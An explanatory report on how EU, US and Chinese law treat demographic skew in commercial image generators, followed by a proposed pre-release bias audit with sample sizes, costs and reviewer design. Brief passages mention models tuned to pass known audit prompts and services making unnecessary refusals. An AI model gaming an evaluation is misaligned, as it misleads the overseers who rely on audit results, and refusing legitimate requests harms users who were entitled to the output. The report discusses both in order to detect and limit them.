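A company about to sell an image generator in December 2026 has legal duties in the European Union, the United States and China, but few of them concern who appears in its pictures. No EU or US law sets the mix of people a model must show when the prompt leaves this open, or specifically requires a developer to measure that mix. China prohibits discriminatory content and requires a minimum share of generated output to be acceptable. But each image is judged separately, so the test would probably miss a model's tendency to show one demographic group by default.

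### The European Union

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Its duties for a text-to-image model depend first on whether the model is "general-purpose". Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. A smaller model can still qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one may not if it performs only narrow tasks, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

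Stable Diffusion 1.4 would fall near the threshold. Its model card reports 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips, which comes to about 7 × 10²² operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Today's leading image models probably used far more.

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The provider must also have a copyright policy, give information to businesses that build on the model, and keep technical documentation for regulators. The documentation must cover where the data came from, how the provider selected it and, where applicable, its methods for detecting identifiable biases. This is the closest the Act comes to a bias duty for an ordinary image model. It requires a description of methods rather than any particular result, and the public has no right to see the documentation.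 The Act also does not require the public summary to include a count of the people in the training pictures. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties.

A company that merely rents someone else's model through an API is not the model's provider, so these duties fall on the original developer.

Providers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the European Commission says include risks to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Stereotyping by a product with hundreds of millions of users could arguably qualify, but the Act doesn't name it as a systemic risk or set a test for it.

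The Act's most explicit rules on bias apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General image generators are not classed as high-risk. *It's complicated* (2025) argues that even for high-risk systems, the non-discrimination rules concentrate on training data and offer users few safeguards based on output. Rules focused on training data would fit image generators poorly, because guidance and prompt rewriting can change who appears in an image without changing that data.

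### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, including data on ethnicity, but the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to other AI systems and models, although it explicitly creates no obligation to check for bias.

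The permission is also narrow. A developer can use it only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not give other parties access. Counting generated faces probably doesn't require this permission, because those faces don't normally belong to real people. The change matters more to a developer that wants to label the people in its training photographs. The ban on sharing could make it hard for an outside auditor to check those labels.

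Two other duties bind sellers of image generators this month. First, they must mark images as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Act's transparency duties, and the Omnibus gave sellers of generators already on the market four more months to add the marks. The second duty is a ban on systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

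The sexual-image ban shows that EU lawmakers can regulate what an image generator produces. It covers systems designed to make such images. It also covers general systems that lack adequate safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Lawmakers have not written a similar rule against drawing every CEO as a man, though that outcome can be just as foreseeable and reproducible.

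A separate law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer for the biggest services. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on the right to non-discrimination. Under the Omnibus, regulators start from these assessments when an AI system is one of these services or part of one. An image generator inside a major search engine could therefore need an assessment that considers stereotyping. The law doesn't specify how many images to generate for the assessment or what skew is acceptable.

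### Federal rules in the United States

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is the US federal rule that most directly concerns demographic defaults, and it discourages some corrections to them. It objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", among other practices. The order is partly a response to the Gemini episode, and its examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

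The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It doesn't regulate private sales. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for taking the model out of service. The order defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so it covers a chatbot but not a product that only makes images.

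*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, partly closes that gap by telling agencies that buy image tools to use its documentation guidance "where practicable". For language models, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of the vendor's bias evaluations. In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) treats both principles as binding on agencies that buy language models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

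A vendor that rewrites prompts for diversity may still be able to sell to the government. The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, and the order lets vendors comply by disclosing system prompts and similar documents. A visible rewriter that leaves historical scenes alone is therefore safer than a hidden one. It is less clear how an agency would treat a model that its developer retrained to match workforce statistics, because the retraining deliberately changes representation but does so for accuracy. An uncorrected model that draws almost all CEOs as men doesn't clearly break either principle, because the order mainly targets deliberate ideological choices.

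The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, published a voluntary *Generative AI Profile* in 2024. The profile lists "harmful bias and homogenization" as one of 12 risks and gives the example of image models that underrepresent women and racial minorities among CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges. It suggests measuring stereotyping in output and comparing performance across demographic groups, but sets no pass mark. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the wider NIST framework to which the profile belongs, so a company should check for revisions before citing the profile.

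A developer's claims about its tests can also create liability. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against IntelliVision over its claim that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. A company that called its image generator "unbiased" without good evidence would take a similar risk.

### Could a government require a demographic target?

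Mucher and colleagues argue that a US public institution would have a weak legal basis for requiring an image generator to match a particular racial mix. In its 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". A required mix could also be compelled speech, because the government would be making a company express a message it had not chosen.

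The comparison with Harvard is imperfect because university applicants compete for places, and generating a picture of a fictional doctor doesn't deprive anyone of one. The speech argument is stronger because pictures are expression. Under either argument, a private company can still choose its own target, because these constitutional limits apply to government.

A law requiring companies to publish the counts would probably be easier to defend. Mucher and colleagues contrast two court cases about online platforms. In one, a court rejected a California requirement that companies judge whether their content might harm children. In the other, a court declined to block a Texas requirement that companies disclose how their algorithms work. A requirement to publish the share of women among generated CEOs looks more like the Texas one, as long as the law doesn't also require the company to declare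 that share fair or unfair.

### State laws on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, with a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the law never took effect. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case with an equal-protection argument, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In May the state replaced it with a law that drops the anti-discrimination duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

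The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), will barely affect a general image generator. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. It excludes advertising and marketing. It also excludes tools that answer questions or generate content in conversation with consumers, as long as nobody markets them for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use.

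A company's legal position changes if it sells its model as part of a hiring product. Colorado courts would divide fault for unlawful discrimination between the developer and the business using the product. The developer would be liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, and could not use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the customer.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring and other employment decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove that intent. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI has challenged that law in court as well. None of these laws sets a test for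 the demographics that an image model depicts by default.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The duty applies to algorithm design, the choice of training data, and the service itself.

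A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out tests for this. It took effect in November 2025, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) provides an English translation. The standards catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it carries more weight than that suggests because it supports the filing and evaluation of services that could shape public opinion.

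The standard lists 31 safety risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's output must contain none of them. The February 2024 document on which the standard is based also lists 31 risks, nine of which are kinds of discriminatory content, including discrimination by ethnicity, gender and age. Under the standard, providers must also sample each data source before collecting from it, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

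The pass rate works for openly discriminatory pictures, such as one that mocks an ethnic group, but is much less suited to a demographic default, because no single picture of a male doctor is discriminatory. The rate also covers all the risks together, so a service could pass even if most of its failures involved gender. Article 4 is broader. It applies to the choice of training data, so it might cover a severe skew, but it doesn't specify what mix of people would comply.

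The standard also limits unnecessary refusals, which were Gemini's other fault. Providers must refuse requests that are clearly extreme or clearly seek illegal content, but answer all others. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, reports that a service may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 legitimate questions. Like OpenAI's averages, an overall refusal rate could hide frequent refusals of requests about one group.

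### Why a hiring tool is easier to challenge

Discrimination law deals mainly with how people are treated. Suppose a hiring tool advances 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is half the men's, and US agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a rough sign of a discriminatory effect. Each rejected woman can identify an employer, a decision and a job she may have lost. New York City requires a bias audit each year before an employer uses such a tool, as Mucher and colleagues note.

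If an image generator draws 97 male CEOs and three female ones, it has not turned down an applicant. A woman who sees the pictures may feel discouraged, but she would struggle to prove that the developer denied her an opportunity or gave her worse service than a man who typed the same prompt. The experiments on viewers would not prove that she lost a job because of the pictures, either.

An April 2025 executive order directed US agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects. This makes hiring cases over such practices harder, but applicants can still sue on their own behalf.

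European law has a similar gap. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, warn that it is often unclear how far technical measures of bias overlap with discrimination in the legal sense. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services also expressly does not apply to the content of media and advertising.

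### When the business using the images may be liable

Advertising for housing and jobs is an exception in the United States. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference, whether in words or pictures. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), Black plaintiffs alleged that property advertisements in the newspaper had shown almost only white models for 20 years, and that the few Black models mostly appeared in service roles. A federal appeals court let the case proceed.

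A landlord who repeatedly asks a generator for "a happy couple in their new apartment" and publishes only pictures of white couples could face a similar claim. Lack of intent might not be a defence, because the Ragin court asked what the advertisements would suggest to an ordinary reader. One picture would be much weaker evidence than a long campaign.

US employment law prohibits job advertisements that indicate a preference based on race or sex. A recruitment campaign that showed only young white men could be evidence of such a preference, especially if the company's hiring followed the same pattern. In the 2008 *Feryn* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer discriminated by publicly stating that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. A skewed set of pictures is far less explicit, so the ruling offers only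 limited support for a claim based on images alone.

In these cases the advertiser or employer is the more obvious defendant, because it selected and published the pictures. A claim against the generator's developer would be more plausible if the developer had marketed the tool for housing or job advertisements and knew about the skew. Checking a whole campaign before publication is an easy precaution for a business customer, regardless of what the developer has tested.

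### Duties by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction and rule | Main duty | Who bears it | Must output be tested for demographic bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Publish a training-data summary and keep technical documentation | Model provider | No |
| EU: AI Act, image systems | Mark AI images and prevent prohibited sexual images | Mainly the system provider | No |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including to non-discrimination | Very large platforms and search engines | No set test |
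| US: federal purchasing | Supply documents and meet two principles | Vendors of language models; image tools "where practicable" | No, but agencies may ask for results |
| US: NIST profile | None; voluntary guidance | Nobody | Recommended |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Disclose information about tools used in major decisions | Developers and business users of those tools | No |
| New York City | Audit hiring tools for bias each year | Employers using the tools | Yes, but only hiring tools |
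| US: housing and job advertising | Avoid indicating a prohibited preference | Mainly advertisers and employers | No |
| China: Interim Measures and national standard | Prevent discrimination; 90% of sampled output free of listed risks | Provider of a public service | For discriminatory content, but probably not for defaults |

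## What should an audit before commercial release contain?

No EU or US law prescribes a test for who appears in generated images, so a developer that wants one has to assemble it from published proposals. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes the most complete process. The team, most of whom worked at Google, wrote it for a company's own auditors. The auditors establish what a product is for and whom it could harm, find out who built each part, collect the documentation, run tests, and agree with the engineers on what to fix. Each stage produces documents that let someone later reconstruct why the company released the product. The team call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they want an audit to be able to stop a launch.

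Their process covers AI in general and leaves open how small a gap between groups has to be for a product to be acceptable. Smith and colleagues find that most research on image generators leaves this open too. Many studies choose an ideal, such as equal shares, and report how far a model's output is from it. The survey calls this target fairness. Threshold fairness adds a rule, fixed in advance, for how much distance is acceptable after accounting for sampling and labelling errors. Smith and colleagues consider a target enough for exploring or comparing models, but think anyone who claims that a model is fit to deploy also needs a threshold.

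A release audit can combine these proposals with several others. The developer defines the uses and the people affected, documents the data, chooses targets, sets limits, and tests the whole product. The developer then fixes what fails, retests, publishes the results, and keeps monitoring after each update.

### Uses, people and data

How much a skew matters depends partly on whether the generator is illustrating a school textbook, a job advertisement or a fantasy novel. Raji and colleagues borrow a method from aerospace engineering in which the team lists possible failures and ranks them by likelihood and severity. For a recruitment product, depicting every engineer as a man would rank high on both. The researchers also want people from affected groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

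An audit should cover more than gender and race. In *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a Stanford policy brief, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) report that 96% of the kitchens and 99% of the front doors Stable Diffusion generated were North American in style. They don't provide an audit procedure, but they argue that technical fixes are insufficient, ask policymakers to support research into social bias and power as well as software, and call for critical reflection on whether and how to release these systems. That is a good reason to let an audit end in a decision not to sell a model for some purposes. Developers can record such decisions in the section for out-of-scope uses in the template from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018).

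*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions about how a dataset's creators collected and filtered the data, whether they kept the raw version, and which groups of people it identifies and in what proportions. An image generator needs a more specific count. For images captioned "doctor", for example, the developer should report the share of women before and after each filter, and separately for captions that do and don't mention gender, since a model responds differently to the two. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so an outside auditor would have to check a sample of the data.

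### Targets and limits for three kinds of prompt

Some prompts should produce a variety of people and others should not, so a single diversity score can't be the pass mark. The limits in this table are one possible set.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What the product should do | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "a CEO" | Vary the people | Women's share no more than 10 points outside the range between workforce statistics and an equal split |
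| Fixed context | "the signing of the Declaration of Independence" | Show the kind of people who were there | Wrong demographics in under 2% of images |
| Names a group | "a woman mover carrying boxes" | Show that person without adding a stereotype | Requested group in at least 95% of images, with success and refusal rates within 5 points between groups |

A developer could justify other numbers, but it has to write them down, with its reasons, before it sees any results. Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely justify their targets.

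For underspecified prompts, the range runs between the two most common targets, the real-world share and 50%, so the audit doesn't have to choose one. Women are 31% of US chief executives, so the range is 31% to 50%, and the 10-point tolerance widens it to 21% to 60%. For social workers, 82% of whom are women, the range with tolerance would be 40% to 92%. A range for race is harder to set because the reference population depends on where the customers live. A company that sells worldwide might set a minimum instead, for example that at least 20% of the people shown have skin in the darker half of the Monk scale.

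The audit needs counts for combinations such as darker-skinned women, because a model can meet separate limits for gender and skin tone while its images leave out a whole group. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with Emma DeGraffenreid's failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of a job.

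For prompts that name a group, an audit can follow the design of *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which gives each scene a neutral prompt, one that asks for the stereotype and one that asks for its opposite. In scenes where all three neutral images from Qwen-Image showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It still drew the stereotype in 31% of the images that should have contradicted it. Every image sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation" showed a man. The researchers had selected scenes with a strong default, so these rates don't describe ordinary prompts, but a release audit should include such scenes because failures are likely there.

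Some attributes don't show up reliably in a picture. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and social class, the software used to classify the neutral images returned "neither" more than 70% of the time. A low stereotype count for these attributes is therefore not enough to pass a model, and people have to look at the pictures instead.

### What a sample can prove

If a model draws women in a share p of its images, the chance of seeing none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

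p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An auditor who sees no women in 20 pictures of engineers can't conclude that the model never draws them, because at 95% confidence women could still appear in up to 14% of such pictures. With 100 images this upper limit falls to 3%, and with 400 to 0.7%.

To estimate a share near 50% with a margin of 5 points either way, the auditor needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385 images

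OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt in its 2025 tests. That sample could reveal a strong skew, but the margin of error for a single prompt was about 22 percentage points.

The tolerance also has to be wider than the margin of error. Suppose the whole 95% confidence interval must fall inside the permitted range. With 400 images and a tolerance of 5 points, a model that drew exactly 31% women for "a CEO" would fail about half the time by chance. With a tolerance of 10 points, it would fail less than 1% of the time. Using the 5-point tolerance would require roughly 1,500 images for each subject.

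### A worked plan

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Images per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 40 subjects in 4 phrasings | 100 | 16,000 |
| Fixed context | 30 scenes | 100 | 3,000 |
| Names a group | 60 scenes with 2 groups each | 50 | 6,000 |
| All | 310 | | 25,000 |

Suppose the four phrasings of "a CEO" produce 10, 25, 40 and 45 women per 100 images. That is 120 women in 400 images, or 30%, with an interval of about 25% to 35%. The subject passes, but the developer should still publish the 10% result for the first phrasing, because a user who chooses it will get men in about 90% of images. A model with 3% women, the share Sufian and colleagues found in FLUX.1-dev, would fail by a wide margin.

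With 40 subjects, chance alone can produce failures. If the true share for every subject were exactly 50% and the permitted range ended at 60%, each subject would have about a 2% chance of failing, and the probability of at least one failure would be over half. The plan can allow one retest of a failed subject, with 400 new images, if this rule is set before testing begins.

The developer can be 95% confident that the error rate for the historical scenes is below 2% if no more than about 47 of the 3,000 images are wrong. The 97% match that OpenAI reported for 4o implies a 3% error rate, which would exceed this limit if the prompts were comparable. For any one scene, 100 correct images out of 100 show only that its error rate is below about 3%.

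Of the 6,000 images for named groups, 3,000 come from requests that agree with a stereotype and 3,000 from requests that contradict it. The difference between the two success rates therefore has a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points. For comparison, Qwen-Image's success rates differed by 24 points across all the scenes in IMPLICIT-Bench.

The auditor should run all of this in the finished product, in fresh conversations and at default settings, so that the results reflect the effects of prompt rewriting and filters. A request that returns no image counts as a refusal and stays in the totals. Also testing the model on its own helps locate the cause of a failure, but it can't replace the product test.

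The plan must also name the labelling method. IMPLICIT-Bench used two AI judges on the same neutral images. One detected the stereotype in 52.5% of them and the other in 37.0%. A developer that chose its judge after seeing both figures could turn a failure into a pass. Software can label all 25,000 images, and three people can check a random 1,000 to estimate its error rate.

### Who looks at the pictures

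Counts won't reveal a pose or setting that demeans the people shown. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) show why the choice of reviewers matters in *Whose View of Safety?*. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and each person rated about 50 generated images for harm. The images came from a set of 1,000, including 450 that concerned bias, which people trained in safety policy had already rated.

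The trained raters and two automatic safety classifiers all judged 307 of the 450 bias examples safe. All three missed a high proportion of the examples that were harmful by the diverse raters' most common score. The South Asian, Latino and Black rater groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias examples that people outside the group would probably have passed. The researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the miss rates would be lower on a random sample. Agreement among the diverse raters was weak, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An audit should therefore report ratings by group, because an average would hide a problem that only one group recognises.

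It is too early to replace these people with software. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate images as a member of each group would, the correlation between its scores and the real ratings was only about 0.23. A larger model might do better.

### What it would cost

*GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high*, a blog comparison by Joe (2026), reports that OpenAI lists GPT Image 2 at $0.006, $0.053 or $0.211 per image of the same size, depending on quality. Another blog, The Rogue Marketing (2026), gives Google's price for Nano Banana 2.

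| Model and setting | Price per image | 25,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, low quality | $0.006 | $150 |
| GPT Image 2, medium quality | $0.053 | $1,325 |
| GPT Image 2, high quality | $0.211 | $5,275 |
| Nano Banana 2, 1024 × 1024 pixels | $0.067 | $1,675 |
| Nano Banana 2, same size in batches | $0.034 | $850 |

These are spring 2026 prices for outside customers. Newer models are unlikely to change the cost much. OpenAI lists *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* at $30 per million image output tokens, half of what Google charges for Nano Banana 2, though the two models may use different numbers of tokens per image. The lowest quality setting is cheap, but the auditor should use the setting that customers use.

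Human ratings cost more than generating the images. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50 for about 50 images, or $0.45 per rating. At that rate, having 25 diverse raters for each of 1,000 images would cost $11,250, and the three-person label check would add $1,350. Including the cost of medium-quality images, one round of the audit comes to about $14,000, and a full retest doubles that. This estimate excludes the recruitment platform's fees, labelling software and auditors' salaries, which could easily exceed the costs it includes.

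### Fixing, retesting and publishing

After a fix, the developer should repeat the whole audit, not just the part that failed, because correcting a gender skew can worsen a racial one, and added variety might appear in historical scenes where it is inaccurate. The developer should also record every attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

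A company that still misses a limit can delay the release, exclude the affected uses, or release anyway and publish the failure, but it shouldn't loosen the limit.

Mitchell and colleagues' model card template covers most of what to publish, including the intended uses, the decision thresholds, and results for individual demographic groups and combinations of them. An image generator's card should add the results for each prompt, the refusals, and the exact version, date and settings. Recent image model cards from OpenAI and Google contain no demographic results, so even a partial table would be an improvement.

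Audit results expire quickly. OpenAI's image generation guide already lists GPT-Image-2.6, which has a new setting for how much planning the model does before it draws. An audit of version 2.5 can't show how the new version or the new setting affects the way the model depicts people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. It also proposes periodic in-depth reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

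A developer could monitor the model by generating 100 new images for each of ten subjects every week, which would cost $53 a week at medium quality. If the audit had found that 40% of the images for a subject showed women, a drop to 20% would almost certainly stand out. In any one week, the developer would miss a drop to 30% about half the time, so they should also combine the weekly counts.

### Who should run the audit?

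Internal auditors can see the training data and intermediate versions of the model, and they can act before anyone buys it. But they work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes objectivity difficult and that an audit can turn into reputation management. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that enforcement of an internal audit depends on the company's goodwill.

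Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research and now at the auditing institute AVERI, and his colleagues want outside auditors to have access to confidential material. Under their proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers. The proposal focuses on safety and security rather than demographic bias, but its rules on independence could easily apply to bias audits. A sensible arrangement would be for the developer's staff to run the 25,000-image test and for an outside auditor to approve the limits beforehand, add secret prompts, and repeat a sample of the tests.

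### Objections

People disagree about the right demographic mix, so any pass mark may look arbitrary. For this reason, Mucher and colleagues decline to set one and would instead give schools and other buyers the measurements and let them decide. One school district may want images that match its own population, while another may want more of the groups that professions have excluded. Publishing the counts for each prompt would let buyers make that choice, but the developer still needs a limit for its model's default output. A broad range is easier to defend than a single figure, because a model that shows women in 3% of its images of chief executives fails under every serious proposal.

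Developers could also train a model to do well on the known prompts. To detect this, the auditor can publish 20 of the 40 subjects and keep the other 20 secret. If the model does much better on the public ones, the developer has probably tuned it to them. The developer may see the secret prompts once the auditor has submitted them, so each audit needs new ones. Smith and colleagues add that a model can produce an equal split and still serve a group badly. The diverse raters are a partial defence against models that produce an equal split but portray a group wrongly.

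For a small firm, $14,000 plus salaries is a burden. Mucher and colleagues say cost limited which models they could test. Raji and colleagues allow a lighter version of their process where the stakes are lower. A firm that rents a model could rely on the developer's published results and test only what its own product changes. Generating 400 images for each of ten subjects would cost about $212 at medium quality, before labelling.

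Anyone can retrain an open model after release, and the original developer can't test versions that don't exist yet. The developer can test the version it publishes, at the guidance settings it recommends, and release the audit's prompts and code with the model. Anyone who modifies the model and sells the result should then repeat the audit. That requirement won't cover hobbyists who share modified models for free, and an audit before release can't test their versions either.

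Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. The share of women among generated engineers reveals very little about how a model works, and any competitor with a few hundred dollars can measure it. Training data is more sensitive. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may withhold details about it, but ask the company to publish at least basic information, such as how groups are distributed in the data. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, then publishing a redacted report.

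The Stanford brief implies that even a model's owners will struggle to anticipate or measure all its biases. An audit like this one can miss a stereotype that nobody thought to include. This is a reason to let the public submit complaints and to add each confirmed failure to the next round of tests.

### Dividing the work

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the data, test the model, publish results for each prompt, announce updates |
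| Company that builds a product on the model | Choose targets for its users, test the finished product, let users specify whom they want, retest after any change |
| Business that publishes the images | Describe the people when the purpose requires it, check historical scenes, review the whole set before publication |

Each company should test what it alone controls. The model's developer should examine the training data, because no one else can. If a homework app adds "cheerful and colourful" to every request, the app's maker has to test whether those words change who appears in the images, because the developer can't know they will be added. OpenAI and Google sell both models and finished products, so they have both sets of duties for their own apps.

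Only the business that publishes the images can check the final selection, because nobody earlier in the chain sees it. If a product passes its audit and 31% of the chief executives it draws are women, a recruiter who generates six pictures for a campaign will still get six men about 11% of the time. The recruiter may also pick the most conventional-looking pictures from a larger batch.
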